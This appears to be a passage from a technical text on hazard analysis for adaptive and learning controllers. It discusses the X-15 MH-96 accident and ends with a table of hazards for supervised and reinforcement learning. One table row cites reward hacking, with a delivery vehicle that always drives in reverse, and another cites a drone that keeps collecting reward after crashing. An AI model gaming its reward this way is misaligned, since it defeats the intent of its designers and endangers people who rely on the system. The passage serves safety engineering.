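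A controller that keeps learning after release may, within an hour, have different weights from those that were tested. Two aircraft of the same type can also end up with different weights. Bragg and Habli therefore suggest a safety argument that covers these changes. It must show that the system is always in a safe configuration, changing safely to another, or able to reach a fail-safe state. For an aircraft, this could mean a limit on how far the weights can change, a saved set of weights to fall back on, and a switch that stops the learning.

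### The X-15 accident

Such a switch is not always enough. On 15 November 1967 an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. The aircraft was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive control system, the MH-96. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident in which the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control died.

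The MH-96 was not a neural network. It adjusted gains, the numbers that set how strongly the control surfaces respond when the aircraft's rotation differs from what the pilot wants. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) describes how the MH-96 checked its own commands for oscillation. It lowered the gain if the oscillation passed a threshold and raised the gain otherwise. This kept the gain about as high as it could be without making the aircraft unstable. The system had flown many times with great success, and pilots rated the aircraft at least as highly as the other two X-15s.

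Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight from its records. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, arcing in the motor of a scientific experiment began to disturb the electrical system and continued to do so for nearly three minutes. The aircraft slowly drifted to the right, and shortly after the arcing ended Adams reported that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and went into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

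Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Engineers had known that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was at or near its maximum. Barshi and colleagues count this as a contributing factor, along with a cockpit instrument that had two easily confused modes. They also criticise managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and ground controllers for repeatedly telling Adams that the flight looked good. Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillations, but he had a very high workload and unreliable instruments. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* also treats the electrical fault as the initiating event and the adaptive system as a contributor.

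Dydek and colleagues give the adaptive system a larger role. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the wing control surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and went into a spin, and its gains oscillated. They conclude that the MH-96's gains were inadequate for an aircraft that had changed so much, even though the system could adjust them. However, the 80 per cent loss is an assumption, and unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from the spin.

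They also designed a modern adaptive controller that completed the manoeuvre with the same simulated fault. They infer from this that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with today's methods. One simulated fault is too little evidence for that claim, especially since Barshi and colleagues also found causes in the instruments, the electrical system and ground control.

The investigators blame the gain that the MH-96 reached rather than the speed at which it adapted, so the X-15 accident is not a clear case of an excessive learning rate. It is more useful as a warning that an adaptive system can work well on dozens of flights and then make an emergency worse. In STPA's terms, adaptation continued too long, and an analyst can ask whether the same could happen in any controller that learns in operation.

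### Shared hazards and those of reinforcement learning alone

| Source of the hazard | Where it can arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable learning rate | Every network trained by gradient steps | The weight k of the drone varies too widely |
| Conditions missing from training | All kinds of learning | The forest drone trained without wind |
| Loss or reward that leaves something out | All kinds of learning | A car steers at an obstacle, midway between two safe paths |
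| Network that engineers cannot divide into parts | Any network that turns sensor readings directly into commands | A network turns camera images into steering angles |
| Loss of an earlier ability | Fine-tuning and learning in operation | The drone can no longer fly outdoors |
| Learning too fast for the delay in the loop | Learning in operation | The drone has γ = 10 and a delay of 0.1 seconds |
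| Bad update that spoils later training data | Mainly reinforcement learning | The bidding policy stops winning and receives no useful signal |
| Dangerous exploration | Mainly reinforcement learning on a real machine | A robot tries a movement that tips it over |
| Reward hacking | Reinforcement learning alone | The delivery vehicle always drives in reverse |
| Failure to recognise the end of an episode | Reinforcement learning alone | A drone keeps collecting reward after a crash |

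Hazard analysis for reinforcement learning needs its own questions about the reward, exploration and how episodes end. An analyst who used only a checklist for supervised learning would probably miss them. There is also a practical argument for a separate method. A general method can become so vague that its only guidance is to look for a "wrong setting", whereas AMLAS-RL specifies which plans engineers should write and who should see them.

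But most of the table applies beyond reinforcement learning. Even the clearest finding of the RL-STPA study, the lack of wind in training, would apply to a controller trained by imitation on recordings from calm days. Smith and colleagues defined their hazard contribution modes for any learning scheme, so those modes are a better starting point. A company that analysed only its reinforcement learning controllers would overlook the perception network that supplies them with data, and an excessive learning rate in training that network could cause the same crash.

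The best arrangement is a common analysis with a short supplement for each kind of learning. The common part would cover the data, the objective, the learning rate and its schedule, and the choice of checkpoint. AMLAS and AMLAS-RL already come close to this, though a team would have to add its own comparison of learning rates. The team should establish early on whether the weights can still change after release. If they can, it has to analyse the learning rate together with the delays in the control loop, whether or not the controller learns from a reward.
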